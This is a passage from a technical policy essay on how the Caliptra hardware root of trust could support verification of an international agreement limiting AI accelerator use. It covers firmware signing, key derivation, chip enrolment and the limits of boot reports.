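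The owner's signature protects the host in return. The inspector's government might order the vendor to sign firmware that leaks model weights or stops the chips from working during a crisis. If the owner's hash is in the fuses, that firmware won't run until the owner signs it too. If it isn't, the government could sign the firmware with an owner key it generated itself, but it would still have to get the firmware onto the chips, for example by breaking into the controller that manages each server.

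An owner that signs every update without examining it loses most of this protection, since the vendor could hide harmful code in an ordinary security patch. To catch this, the host would need to read the source code and confirm that the patch was built from that code.

The vendor can also stop signing. The firmware already on the chips would keep running, but the host could not fix any flaws found later. The inspector's government could use this as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

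This arrangement comes closest to passing the test, as long as the owner's hash is in the fuses, the vendor cannot override it, and the chips reject old commercial firmware. However, if the vendor's home country is also bound by the agreement and uses the same accelerators in its own datacenters, the arrangement does not work for those chips, because their vendor and owner are under one government.

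### Vendor in a third country

If the vendor is in a third country, neither government can simply order it to sign firmware. The host needs the vendor's cooperation to run secret firmware, and the inspector's side needs the owner's cooperation to install anything harmful. The inspector can no longer compel the vendor to list every version it has signed, so the agreement would have to provide for the vendor or its government to supply that list.

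How well a vendor in a third country works depends on whether that country can resist pressure. The vendor probably wants to sell to both sides, and its government may be allied with one of them. If the third country does whatever the host asks, the inspector is no better off than with a vendor in the host's country. If it does whatever the inspector's government asks, the host is no better off than if it had imported from the inspector's country.

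Where the signing keys are kept may matter more than where the vendor is headquartered. CHIPS Alliance recommends that vendors create their LMS keys on several hardware security modules (devices that store private keys and sign with them) in different places, which protects the vendor if one site is destroyed. But any one LMS key and an ECDSA key are enough to sign a package. Modules in four countries would give four governments a chance to seize an LMS key. The parties to an agreement would want signing to require several governments to act together.

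### A treaty body as the owner

Caliptra's firmware manifest holds signatures from a vendor and an owner, and the ROM checks no others. Adding a third signer would require a new ROM and therefore new chips. On existing designs, a treaty body would have to take over or share one of the two roles, or work without signing the firmware.

The owner's role is easier to take over than the vendor's because the owner's hash can be set in the field. With inspectors present, the host could burn the hash of the treaty body's keys into each chip that doesn't yet have an owner's hash. The ROM would then reject any package the treaty body had not signed, including every commercial version the vendor had already signed. The parties therefore wouldn't have to revoke keys or raise the counter to block Caliptra's old firmware. The protection would survive a power cycle, and it would work even if the vendor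 obeyed the host's government.

The current specification allows this because it does not limit who may be the owner. But the host can still change the firmware that controls the links unless the chip also enforces the signed manifest for that firmware.

The main drawback is delay. If researchers publish an attack and the treaty body takes three weeks to review the vendor's signed fix, every accelerator in the cluster remains vulnerable in the meantime. If the treaty body needs unanimous agreement among its members, a rival state could block the fix altogether. The host also loses its own signature, which protected it against a foreign vendor, and can only refuse to load firmware it does not trust.

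Burning the hash is permanent. If the agreement ended or the treaty body lost its keys, the chips would still require its signature and could never receive another update. Ownership transfer would make this reversible. Hillier and Zhang describe a similar arrangement for cloud companies, in which a customer holds the signing key while the company keeps the locking key so it can take the machine back.

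A host that held the locking key could likewise remove the treaty body at any time. The treaty body would therefore need both keys, and the vendor's override would have to be off. The treaty body would also need to read everything it signs carefully. CHIPS Alliance's *MCU Firmware Format* describes a header in the firmware for the subsystem's control processor that can instruct the ROM to release the chip's owner at start-up.

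Chips that the host sells raise a further problem, because anyone can become the owner of a Caliptra chip once the treaty body releases it. OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, has a state in which the chip accepts a new owner only if the current owner has endorsed that new owner. With that option, a treaty body could release a chip only to a buyer that has joined the agreement.

### Sharing a signing key

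In a threshold signature scheme, several parties each hold a share of one private key, and a set number of them must cooperate to sign.

The simplest way to split a secret number uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7, and the line starts at a height of 7 and rises by 3 with each step. The three parties receive its heights after one, two and three steps, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two parties can draw the line and trace it back to 7. A single party can't work out the secret, because a line from any starting height could pass through its one point. Real schemes use much larger numbers and combine the parties' partial signatures without reconstructing the key.

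The result is an ordinary signature to the ROM, so current chips could accept a jointly controlled owner key, although CHIPS Alliance does not describe this use. A joint vendor key would have to exist before manufacture, because the factory burns in the hash of the vendor's list of keys. Every key on that list would have to be under joint control, or the vendor could sign firmware with any key it held alone.

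If the host and the treaty body must both sign as owner, either can block an urgent patch. A two-of-three scheme, with shares for the host, the inspector's state and a neutral party, would remove that veto. The host and the neutral party could approve a patch over the inspector's objections, but they could also approve firmware that breaks the agreement, so much would depend on the choice of neutral party.

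The ROM requires two signatures made with different algorithms, so the parties would need a threshold method for each. Methods for ECDSA are well established, but those for ML-DSA are newer. LMS is awkward because the parties would have to ensure that they never reused a one-time key.

An easier option, based on the manifest's layout, would be for one party to hold the ECDSA private key and the other the ML-DSA private key. The ROM requires both signatures and does not check whether they came from the same organisation, so both parties would have to approve every package. This needs no new cryptography or hardware, but each party's veto would depend on a single algorithm. If the party with the ML-DSA key had a large quantum computer, it could forge the ECDSA signature and approve firmware without the other party.

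Hillier and Zhang suggest a different form of joint control, in which several parties could agree on the permitted firmware through a signing service, which would then sign it with one key. This avoids adding another signature to each piece of firmware. But they note that if the owner has to keep control of some firmware that only it signs, the chip would need a third layer of signatures for the customer, which their specification does not cover.

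In a treaty, a more serious objection to a signing service is that its operator could sign without the other parties' agreement, or a government could force it to. A threshold key would avoid this. The complaint about the workload of earlier ownership schemes matters less here, since the parties would approve each firmware version once instead of authorising every chip.

### A list outside the chip

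The treaty body could also do without a key and instead publish a list of permitted hashes for the inspector to use. This works with the current specification and with any Caliptra chip already in a datacenter, provided the chip's reports cover the firmware in question.

A list of approved hashes does not stop firmware from running, so the treaty body cannot block an urgent patch. The host can load the patch as soon as the vendor and owner have signed it, and the treaty body can add the hash later. An agreement might allow a few days for this if the host hands over the source code immediately.

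A host with a cooperative vendor could abuse that allowance by releasing a series of supposed patches that speed up the links. The inspector would see each new hash if she collected reports often enough, and the treaty body could refuse to list the next one. The allowance should therefore be much shorter than the time it takes to train a large model.

A list may be enough if the vendor is in the inspector's country, because the vendor's signature limits what the host can run between reports. If the vendor and the owner both answer to the host's government, the treaty body needs either a signing key, held alone or shared, or reports so frequent that the host can't do anything useful between them.

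## How a Caliptra chip proves that a report is its own

Whether a treaty body signs firmware or only publishes a list of permitted hashes, the inspector judges the chips by their reports, which reach her from the host's building over the host's network. A host that could forge these reports could run any firmware and send her the hashes she expected, without stealing a signing key.

Caliptra guards against this with a chain of identity keys that begins with a secret in each chip and ends with the key that signs the inspector's random number. The chain follows DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a scheme from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. Under DICE, a device derives its keys from a secret and from the hashes of its firmware.

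### Five keys from one secret

Each chip has its own device secret, which comes from 512 random bits. The fuses hold the secret in encrypted form, and Caliptra's hardware decrypts it at each cold boot with another secret, the obfuscation key. The ROM uses the device secret for one calculation and then erases it.

The calculation is an HMAC, a hash with a secret mixed in. Anyone can compute an ordinary hash of a file, but only someone who has the secret can compute an HMAC, and nobody can work backwards from the result to the secret. Caliptra computes several in a row, each with the previous result as its secret. Leaving out some fixed labels, CHIPS Alliance specifies this sequence:

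X1 = HMAC(device secret, a fixed label)

X2 = HMAC(X1, field entropy)

X3 = HMAC(X2, PCR0)

X4 = HMAC(X3, hashes of the runtime firmware and its manifest)

Field entropy is random data that an owner can burn into the fuses after delivery. If the owner hasn't burned any, the ROM uses the blank fuses instead. The chip generates its keys from these results:

| Key | Derived from | Certified by | What changes it |
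|---|---|---|---|
| Initial identity key (IDevID) | X1 | The vendor's provisioning authority | Nothing |
| Local identity key (LDevID) | X2 | The initial identity key | New field entropy |
| FMC alias key | X3 | The local identity key | Also a different FMC, signing key or security setting |
| Runtime alias key | X4 | The FMC alias key | Also different runtime firmware |
| Leaf key | X4, PCR3 and other measurements | The runtime alias key | Also any change in those measurements |

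A certificate is a signed file that ties a public key to its holder. The vendor's provisioning authority, a signing device connected to the production line, issues the certificate for the chip's initial identity key while the chip is in the factory. This certificate contains the chip's serial number and expires on 31 December 9999. The chip writes all the other certificates itself.

Some attestation schemes do not identify individual chips. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes an Intel scheme called EPID, in which a signature shows only that the signer belongs to a group. Under a treaty, such a scheme would let a host use one compliant chip to sign reports for thousands of others.

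The ROM signs the certificate for the local identity key with the initial identity's private key, then erases that private key. It also erases the local identity's private key after using it to sign the certificate for the FMC alias key. Both private keys are gone before any updatable code runs and stay gone until the next cold boot, so an attacker who takes over the firmware cannot sign with them. Caliptra also cannot replace the FMC without a cold boot, because a new FMC would need a new certificate and the key that signs it has been erased.

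### Why different firmware gets a different key

The toy "hash" from the PCR example (multiply by 7, add the measurement, keep the last two digits) shows why. Starting from a secret of 58, permitted firmware with a measurement of 12 gets the key 18, and forbidden firmware with a measurement of 45 gets 51. To sign as the permitted firmware, the forbidden firmware would need 18, which it could calculate only from 58. Someone could work backwards from 51 to 58 with this toy arithmetic, but nobody knows how to do that with HMAC.

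In a real chip, the FMC has X3, uses it to compute X4, and passes only X4 to the runtime firmware. Forbidden runtime firmware still gets a working key with a valid certificate, but the FMC has already put that firmware's hash in the certificate.

The security settings in PCR0 affect the keys too. Two chips with identical firmware get different kinds of certificate if one has anti-rollback switched off, and a chip's alias keys change when someone raises its version counter. The leaf key depends on PCR3, so a chip that updated from A to F and back to A without a restart has a different leaf key from the one it started with.

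Alias and leaf keys therefore change too often to serve as a long-term identity. The local identity key stays the same through every firmware update, so an inspector who wants to recognise a chip next year should record that key.

### One remote check, link by link

The inspector sends a chip a new random number, and the host's server returns seven pieces of evidence. The table follows the list in CHIPS Alliance's main specification, and its last column shows what the inspector has to accept before she can rely on each piece.

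| Evidence | What she checks | What she must already trust |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's certificate for the initial identity key | The provisioning authority's signature and the chip's serial number | That she has the authority's real public key, and that the authority certifies only real chips |
| The certificate for the local identity key | The initial identity's signature | That nobody else has this chip's device secret |
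| The certificate for the FMC alias key | The local identity's signature, the FMC's hash and the security settings | That the chip contains the published ROM, which wrote this certificate |
| The certificate for the runtime alias key | The FMC's signature and the runtime firmware's hash | The FMC version whose hash she has just checked |
| The certificate for the leaf key | The runtime firmware's signature, PCR3 and the other measurements | The runtime version whose hash she has just checked |
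| The update log | That it replays to PCR3 | Nothing more |
| Her random number, signed with the leaf key | That it is the number she sent | That this runtime version uses a leaf key only while the measurements in its certificate are current |

Most of what she must take on trust is in the top rows of the table. Once she accepts the vendor's authority, the ROM and the secrecy of the device secret, she can justify each later link by the one before it, provided she has read the source code of the listed firmware.

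The inspector uses only public keys, so the check requires no secrets. The host's government could run the same check on the same files and get the same answer, which would help if the two sides disagreed about a result.

Caliptra 2.x signs its certificates with both ECDSA and ML-DSA, and the inspector should require both signatures. Version 1.x chips have no hardware for ML-DSA, so a state with a large quantum computer could forge a certificate for any device. CHIPS Alliance does not specify the formats of the update log or the signed random number, so an agreement would have to define them.

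### False chips and copied secrets

The second condition for relying on Caliptra was that nobody can forge a report. The two main ways to forge one are to get the vendor's authority to certify a key that isn't in a real chip, or to copy the secret of a chip that already has a certificate.

A dishonest vendor can easily generate 5,000 key pairs on an ordinary server and certify them as 5,000 accelerators. Caliptra's ROM and firmware are public, so a program on the server can imitate them and answer every request with the hashes of permitted firmware. A remote inspector would see 5,000 compliant chips while the real accelerators run at full speed in another hall.

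An outsider in the factory might be able to do the same. During manufacturing, the chip sends the authority a certificate request containing its new public key. This passes through test equipment, and somebody who controls that equipment could replace the request with their own. CHIPS Alliance says an identity should be impossible to alter, impersonate, clone or extract, but that "Caliptra 1.0 alone does not fully address these properties". It gives the substituted request as its example.

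Version 2.0 closes that gap. The chip adds an HMAC, a code computed with a secret key, to its request. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* says the signing device checks the HMAC before it issues the certificate. The test equipment between them doesn't have the key. But the signing device needs the same key as the chip, so its operator can still approve a false request. If the vendor builds one key into every chip of a model, an outsider could also extract it by taking a single chip apart. CHIPS Alliance expects any secret shared across a design to become worthless within "a number of quarters".

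The second way, copying a secret, gives the forger even more power. With the device secret, he can compute X1 and every result after it, including the keys the chip would have with any firmware he chooses. The reports he signs with those keys are mathematically identical to genuine ones.

How easily someone could copy the secret depends on how the factory made it. In Caliptra 1.x, and in 2.x chips that use the older passive mode, equipment outside Caliptra generates the random bits and sends them to the fuses. That equipment could store a copy or send the same bits to two chips. A copy of the fuse contents is useless without the obfuscation key, which may be the same for a whole model. CHIPS Alliance prefers a key that comes from tiny physical differences between individual chips. Such a key would give two chips different secrets even if their fuses were identical.

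In 2.x subsystem mode, the vendor can have the chip generate the bits. The ROM draws 512 bits from Caliptra's own random number generator and writes them to the fuses, so no factory machine has to handle them. The specification also allows the older method, and a mixture in which the chip combines its own random bits with a value from the factory. An inspector would need to ask which method the vendor used, because "Caliptra 2.x" on a data sheet doesn't identify the method.

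Generating the secret on the chip prevents theft on the production line, but a dishonest vendor could still learn it. Caliptra's generator gets its raw noise from a circuit that the vendor supplies. The generator tests that noise for obvious faults, such as a wire repeating the same bit 41 times in a row. A sequence that looked random but that the vendor could reproduce would pass these tests, and the vendor could then calculate every secret generated from it.

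Other designs also depend on trusted factories. Ménétrey and colleagues note that AMD's attestation for encrypted virtual machines relies on an AMD-issued secret fused into the processor. OpenTitan assumes that the factory making the silicon does not conspire with the company that packages and tests it, although it considers some mitigations in case they do. This assumption is reasonable for two firms with separate owners and reputations, but much less so if both plants are in a country whose government could order them to cooperate.

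A host could also forge reports by exploiting a flaw in permitted firmware. Caliptra keeps its private keys in a hardware store that lets firmware use them but not read them, so a host that takes over the runtime firmware can't copy the runtime alias key. It can still use that key to sign a certificate for a leaf key on its own server. A chip gets the same alias keys every time it starts with the same firmware and settings, so the certificate would look valid long afterwards, whatever the chip was running by then. This follows from the way Caliptra derives its keys, and is another reason to take flawed versions off the permitted list quickly.

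Forgery could also harm the host. If the vendor is in the inspector's country and has copies of the device secrets, that country's government could forge a report showing forbidden firmware and accuse the host of breaking the agreement. The host couldn't prove that its chip hadn't signed the report.

### What field entropy defends against

An owner can't tell whether someone copied a chip's device secret before delivery, so Caliptra lets the owner burn new random bytes, called field entropy, into the chip. The initial identity can't be renewed, and CHIPS Alliance wanted owners to depend on it as little as possible. Caliptra has two field entropy slots of 16 bytes each, and burning either one gives the chip a new local identity at the next cold boot. Someone who copied the device secret in the factory can't calculate the new identity's key without the new bytes.

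Sixteen bytes is 128 bits, which can hold about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

After installation, the owner should accept only the local identity it recorded. The thief still has the initial identity key and can use it to certify a made-up local identity with a valid certificate chain to the vendor.

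The process is most vulnerable when a chip is first installed. CHIPS Alliance tells owners to assume that the thief can already sign with the initial identity key, so they need other evidence that the new local identity comes from the chip they are installing. An owner who installs chips remotely could record the thief's key by mistake. The specification recommends burning the slots in a "clean room environment" and says that the chip should mix the owner's value with random bits of its own.

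Field entropy has other limits:

- It can't help if someone reads the fuses after the owner has burned them, for instance while the chip is away for repair.
- There are only two slots, and each can be burned once. CHIPS Alliance doesn't expect a second-hand buyer to find one free.
- Owners don't have to use it, and a chip with blank slots has a local identity that anyone with the device secret can calculate.
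- Nobody can revoke the certificate for a local identity through Caliptra, so the owner has to keep its own list of valid ones.

The scheme also assumes that the owner is honest. Under a treaty the owner is the host, the party with the most reason to forge reports. If a friendly vendor gave the host the device secrets, and the host knew the contents of the slots, it could calculate the local identity keys itself. A list of public keys from a host that burned the slots without the inspector present would therefore prove nothing to her.

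### Enrolling the chips together

The two sides could deal with this by installing the chips jointly. Nobody has tried this with Caliptra, as far as the project's documents show, but the specification has most of the parts. For each accelerator that arrives:

1. The host's staff and the inspectors connect it to a test machine with no network connection.
2. They check the vendor's certificate for the initial identity and compare the serial number with the vendor's shipping list.
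3. The host burns a random value into one field entropy slot, and the inspectors burn their own into the other. Neither side sees the other's value.
4. They restart the chip from cold, which gives it a new local identity, and check a full report signed over a new random number.
5. Both sides enter the local identity's public key in a register and sign the entry.

From then on, the inspector starts each remote check at the chip's local identity and compares it with the register. She no longer needs the vendor's certificate, and a server that reports made-up chips fails the check because none of their keys are on the register.

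Both sides are protected if each fills one slot. A host or an inspector's government that had a copy of the device secret would still have to guess the other side's 128-bit value. Even a vendor that had rigged the chip's random noise would lack both values. Each side should generate its value on the spot and destroy it afterwards, so that nobody can steal it later.

But both slots are then full, so a chip that went back to the vendor for repair could not get a new local identity, even though the vendor might have read its fuses while it was there. The simplest rule would be to strike repaired chips off the register and replace them. Alternatively, the parties could burn one slot on arrival, with a value that combined secret contributions from both sides, and save the other for a single re-enrolment. That would need a trusted way to combine the two contributions, which the specification doesn't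 provide.

Chips that the host bought before the agreement may have no free slots. The inspectors could still register these chips' local identities, but they would have to assume that the host never extracted or copied the secrets while it had the chips to itself, possibly for years.

A register could be a plain list of keys, or the treaty body could issue its own certificates. CHIPS Alliance lets an owner's certificate authority certify a chip's local identity key, but Caliptra doesn't generate a standard certificate request for it, so the parties would need their own procedure. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes a neater arrangement, with separate identities for the chip's creator and its owner, so an owner can have attestation checked against a certificate authority of its choice. A list is probably enough for a treaty, and removing a chip only requires deleting its entry.

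The ROM in version 2.1 has a command for the end of a chip's life that overwrites the device secret and the field entropy with ones. Running it in front of inspectors would keep anyone from recovering the secrets from discarded hardware. The accelerator might still be able to compute, so the inspectors would also need to see it destroyed or know where it went.

Enrolment would be slow but practical. If a team took five minutes per chip, 50,000 accelerators would take about 4,200 hours, or 52 eight-hour days for ten teams. Where servers hold eight chips, enrolling all eight at once would cut this to about a week. The register would cover only enrolled accelerators. A host could still buy others without declaring them, and Caliptra can't reveal a chip that nobody knows to query.

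The parties would still depend on the vendor. The vendor's certificate is their main evidence, at step 2, that the device on the bench is a genuine accelerator and not a lookalike with a small computer inside. The firmware that burns the slots may also be the vendor's, and it could record both values as they pass through, so both sides would need to read it and check its hash before they started.

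The hardest thing to rule out is a chip whose logic differs from the published design. Such a chip could appear to use the two random values but derive its local identity from a number the vendor knows. The new public key would look as random as a genuine one, and the chip would pass every step of the enrolment. If the vendor is in the host's country, the inspector needs another way to check the silicon. The host has the same problem if the vendor is in the inspector's country.

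## What the boot report covers on an AI accelerator

Even a genuine report from an honestly made chip could leave out the firmware that an agreement is about. Caliptra takes up less than a square millimetre of an accelerator, and the only firmware it always hashes itself is its own. The code that sets link speeds runs on other small processors on the chip, and the report describes that code accurately only if the vendor has integrated Caliptra correctly. CHIPS Alliance provides two ways to integrate it, passive mode and subsystem mode.

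### Passive mode

In passive mode, the accelerator's own start-up code runs the boot and tells Caliptra about it:

1. The power comes on, and the accelerator's ROM and Caliptra's ROM both start.
2. The accelerator's ROM waits until Caliptra is ready, then fetches the first piece of firmware.
3. If this is Caliptra's firmware, the accelerator's ROM hands over the whole file, and Caliptra checks and hashes it. If it is anything else, the accelerator's ROM hashes it and sends Caliptra the hash before running it.
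4. Each piece of firmware then fetches the next one, checks it, hashes it, sends Caliptra the hash and runs it.
5. Once its own firmware is running, Caliptra includes the hashes it has collected in its reports.

For everything except its own firmware, Caliptra receives a 48-byte number but not the file, so it cannot check whether the number is the hash of the file about to run. It also cannot stop that file from running.

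The manifest check in version 1.2, which CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists as firmware-only, improves on this slightly. The accelerator's code sends a hash, and Caliptra checks whether it is on a signed list and returns the result. But the accelerator's code still has to calculate the hash and act on the result.

### Subsystem mode

In subsystem mode, the controller that manages the server sends the chip three files in order: Caliptra's firmware, the manifest, and the firmware for the subsystem's control processor. Caliptra writes the third file into memory that the control processor cannot reach yet and hashes it there itself, so no other part of the chip can supply a false hash. If the hash matches the manifest, Caliptra sets a bit that lets the control processor run the file.

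The control processor then fetches the remaining firmware, including the code for the links. It streams each file through Caliptra's hashing hardware and sends Caliptra a request to authorise it. If the hash is in the manifest, Caliptra sets a "go" bit for the part of the chip that uses the file.

The specification requires Caliptra to authorise a file before the chip runs it. But CHIPS Alliance only makes recommendations about circuits outside the subsystem, so one vendor might wire the go bit so that the link processor physically cannot start without it, while another might rely on firmware to check the bit.

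The control processor also determines which bytes go to Caliptra and which go to the link processor, so doctored control firmware could send the permitted file to Caliptra and a forbidden one to the link processor. An inspector who has read the control firmware's source code can rule this out, because Caliptra itself hashed that firmware and the hash is in the report.

The control firmware has more responsibility during some updates. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* describes chips that hold new firmware in memory that Caliptra cannot read, so the control processor has to calculate the hash and send it to Caliptra, as in passive mode. The document lets vendors decide what the chip does when a file fails the check at start-up, such as going back to an earlier version or stopping.

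The table shows who calculates each hash.

| Code | Passive mode | Subsystem mode |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra's own firmware | Caliptra | Caliptra |
| The ROM that starts the rest of the chip | Nobody | The ROM itself |
| The first firmware that this ROM starts | The ROM | Caliptra |
| Firmware for links, memory and power | Whichever firmware loads it | Caliptra, from bytes that the control processor sends; in some updates, the control processor |

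The second row is the weakest. The control processor's ROM, which differs from vendor to vendor, sends Caliptra its own hash, so a doctored ROM could send the genuine ROM's hash instead. The ROM also copies the hash of the vendor's key list from the fuses into Caliptra. If it supplied a different hash, Caliptra would accept firmware from a different signer, but the inspector could detect this because Caliptra reports the keys it used.

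### Who signs the manifest

According to CHIPS Alliance's *SOC Manifest*, a manifest can list the hashes of up to 127 files. The vendor and the owner each have separate keys for signing it, which they endorse with the keys they use to sign Caliptra's firmware.

However, Caliptra checks the vendor's signature on the list of hashes only if a flag in the manifest is set. Otherwise, the owner's signature is enough.

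This matters most when the vendor is in the inspector's country. That arrangement was useful because the host could run only what the vendor had signed, even between reports. With the flag clear, the host can sign its own link firmware as the owner, and the vendor's signature limits only Caliptra's firmware.

The host cannot simply clear the flag, because the vendor's signature on the manifest's opening section normally covers the flag. But that signature is separate from the one on the list, so if the vendor has ever signed an opening section with the flag clear, the host could reuse that section with a new list of its own. The inspector should ask the vendor whether any such manifest exists. If one does, the parties could retire it by raising the manifest's version counter.

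Each entry in the list also has a flag that, when set, makes Caliptra skip the hash comparison. If it is set for the link firmware, any file can pass as link firmware. Caliptra measures the manifest, so an inspector with a copy can check both kinds of flag on a running chip. Between reports, she has to trust that the vendor and owner have not signed a manifest that turns the checks off.

### More than eight measurements

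Some code and settings must load before Caliptra's firmware runs, including clock settings and chip corrections that the vendor stored in fuses. Caliptra's ROM can store up to eight measurements at this stage, in either mode. If the chip sends more, the specification requires it to disable attestation until the next cold boot. Otherwise the chip would sign a report that looked complete but left out the extra measurements.

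CHIPS Alliance also has Caliptra's firmware disable attestation if something resets Caliptra in the middle of an operation, because its records may be corrupted.

A cloud company would treat a chip that returns no report as a fault to repair, but a host that wanted to avoid a report could cause the failure deliberately, for instance by resetting Caliptra at a bad moment, and then claim that the chip had malfunctioned. An agreement should therefore treat a missing report as a failed one and give the host a short deadline to restart the chip and produce a report. Restarting clears the PCRs, so inspectors should be as concerned about frequent missing reports as about frequent power cuts.

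Once its firmware is running, Caliptra can accept more measurements. It extends PCR31 with the measurements that other parts of the chip deposit. The specification also has it keep a restart counter and a cumulative measurement for each part. CHIPS Alliance gives an example in which a part starts with firmware A, restarts once, updates to B and then restarts twice more:

| Event | Counter | Entry in the host's log |
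|---|---|---|
| Starts with A | 0 | (0, A) |
| Restarts | 1 | None |
| Updates to B | 2 | (2, B) |
| Restarts twice | 4 | None |

The log records only updates, but the counter reads 4, so the inspector can work out that the part loaded A, A, B, B, B. She extends the hashes in that order and compares the result with the cumulative measurement.

If the link firmware changed from a listed version to a full-speed one and back while the power stayed on, this record would show it. But the counter goes up only when another part of the chip reports a change to Caliptra.

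### Measurements that are false

CHIPS Alliance recognises this dependence. The specification's threat table has an entry covering attackers who alter measurements on their way to Caliptra and chips that send it manipulated ones. In the text of version 2.1 as of May 2026, this was the only entry with no countermeasure listed. The checks in subsystem mode make some false measurements harder to send, but the specification does not list them as a countermeasure to this threat.

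NCC Group (2023), a security consultancy that Microsoft hired to assess Caliptra, included attacks on the measurement of outside firmware among its aims. But a review of Caliptra also cannot establish whether the hashes Caliptra receives are correct, because each vendor supplies the code that calculates and sends them.

A false measurement could come about in three ways:

- The host finds a flaw in a permitted, early piece of firmware and uses it to send the wrong hash for the next piece. The report still contains the hash of the flawed firmware, so the inspector can reject the chip once she knows of the flaw.
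- Someone tampers with the signals inside the chip. This requires laboratory equipment and probably ruins some chips, so a host would struggle to do it to thousands of accelerators.
- The vendor builds a start-up ROM that sends false hashes. This would work on every chip at no extra cost, and no hash in the report would give it away.

The third way is the most serious for a treaty, at least where the vendor answers to the host's government. Cloud companies have less reason to worry, because a vendor caught doing this would lose its customers. An inspector would have to read the ROM's source code and then confirm that the chip's ROM was built from it.

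### Which treaty claims a boot report can support

The third condition for relying on Caliptra was that the boot report covers what the agreement is about. Even if every measurement is accurate, the report lists only what the chip loaded and how it was configured. The table compares this with promises a host might make.

| The host's promise | What the boot report shows | What else would have to measure it |
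|---|---|---|
| The chip runs only listed firmware | The hash of each file loaded since power-on, if the vendor's code is honest | Nothing, if reports are frequent enough |
| Debug access is closed | Whether Caliptra's debug port is locked | Nothing, if the vendor has tied the rest of the chip's debug access to Caliptra's |
| The links run slowly | That the chip loaded firmware with a speed limit | Traffic counters in the links and network cards |
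| Each chip connects only to certain others | Nothing | Link hardware that identifies its neighbours, or inspectors who trace the cables |
| The cluster has used less than an agreed amount of computation | Nothing | A counter in each accelerator that survives a power cut |
| The host has not trained a certain kind of model | Nothing | Records of the training program and the model, and a way to test them |
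| The chip is in the declared building | Nothing | Timed replies to nearby servers, or visits |

A boot report covers the first two promises well. For debug access, the certificate that Caliptra's ROM writes for the FMC includes a flag if the debug port is unlocked. CHIPS Alliance also requires Caliptra to clear its secrets if the chip as a whole enters a debug state. Vendors decide how the chip's debug levels map to Caliptra's, so the inspector would need to see that mapping.

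A hash can show that the chip loaded firmware that limits the speed of its links to other chips, but not how much data passed over them. The host might also avoid the limit by sending traffic through the servers' ordinary network cards. CHIPS Alliance intends Caliptra for network cards too, so the inspector might be able to check their firmware in the same way, but she would still need counters to measure the traffic.

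A boot report does not show how much computation an accelerator has done. Suppose a treaty caps any training run at 10²⁶ operations, and the host has 10,000 accelerators that each perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together they would reach the cap in about 58 days, but their boot reports would be the same if they had sat idle.

The accelerator would need to count its own operations. Caliptra could help report the count, because it leaves PCR4 to PCR30 for measurements from the rest of the chip. The firmware could extend one of these registers with the running total every hour, and Caliptra could sign the result. The boot report would show that the counting code was the agreed code.

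This total would be lost when the power goes off, so the firmware would have to save it in flash memory and stop the host from restoring an older, lower total. Caliptra's ownership record solves a similar problem by using a row of fuses to count changes, but a total that changes every hour would soon use up the fuses. The vendor would have to add another kind of counter that can only increase.

A count of operations does not distinguish training a forbidden model from running a weather simulation. To check what the host trained, an inspector would need a record of the training program and copies of the model saved during training. She could then have a computer repeat a randomly chosen stretch of the training and see whether it produced the next saved copy. The host would not want to hand over those copies, so this would have to happen on a machine that both sides trusted. Some proposed monitoring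 hardware would collect the necessary records outside the accelerator.

**Location.** A signed answer shows which chip replied, but not where it was. Timing the reply can limit the distance, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip to the inspector's server takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. Each millisecond of signing time adds another 100 kilometres of uncertainty. CHIPS Alliance did not design Caliptra's services for speed, so a separate, faster circuit might be better for this. Even then, timing could show that a chip had not left the region, but not which building it was in.

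### What the accelerator is working on

Besides knowing which firmware a chip loaded, cloud customers want evidence that their own program is running, that it is using a genuine accelerator, and that the operator cannot read their data. Confidential computing combines two reports to provide this evidence.

The server's main processor produces the first report by hashing the contents of the customer's virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares a physical one with others) as the machine starts, then signing the hash. The second report comes from the accelerator, which must prove its identity and the state of its firmware and configuration to the virtual machine before it receives any data. A draft from the IETF, the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, defines a format for this second report. Work on the draft concentrates on devices that use SPDM, a protocol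 through which one component requests signed measurements from another.

The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token* defines a signed wrapper for the measurements a device reports over SPDM. Caliptra can sign SPDM messages for the rest of the chip, and the reference firmware for its control processor is planned to include SPDM. A vendor that wants an encrypted connection between the virtual machine and the accelerator has to write some of the drivers itself.

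NVIDIA has offered a confidential mode on its datacenter GPUs since the H100. The GPU signs measurements of its firmware, and customers compare them with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

An inspector could ask for both reports and learn that a certain program was running with a certain accelerator attached. That is much closer to what a treaty needs than a boot report, but it has limits:

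- The hash covers the virtual machine as it started. A general-purpose machine could load any training script afterwards, so the agreed program would have to record or refuse whatever it loads later.
- The inspector would need to know what the hashed program does. The host would have to show its source code to someone.
- The design protects a customer from a cloud operator. Under a treaty, the host may be both, and it could leave confidential mode off. The accelerator's firmware would have to refuse all work outside that mode, and the inspector would then be relying on the boot report to show that this firmware was present.

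The accelerator could also record its work directly. A GPU receives its work as many small programs, and the firmware could hash each one and extend a spare PCR with the hash before running it. But training a model and using one both consist largely of matrix multiplication, so the same programs may appear in both. The hashes would therefore be more useful for showing that a chip ran only agreed software than for working out what unfamiliar software was for.

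### When someone takes over the firmware after start-up

A measurement describes a file at the moment the chip loaded it. If the listed link firmware has a flaw that lets a malformed command overwrite part of its memory, the host can start the chip normally, send that command and remove the speed limit. The file's hash has not changed, so the chip's reports still match the list for as long as the power stays on.

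The host is well placed to do this because its own software constantly sends commands to the accelerator, and the host can spend months testing attacks on a chip in its own laboratory. The vendor usually tries to find flaws before attackers do, but a host that finds one has no reason to report it.

Caliptra is harder to attack than the rest of the chip because it runs on its own processor, and other parts of the chip can reach it only through a narrow set of commands. The specification aims to protect the most valuable secrets even if an attacker controls all the updatable code on the chip, including Caliptra's. This protects the chip's identity, but it does not ensure that the link firmware behaves as intended.

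Several measures would reduce the risk:

- Vendors could put the speed limit in hardware that the firmware can set once at each start-up and cannot change afterwards. An attacker who took over the firmware later would find the limit locked.
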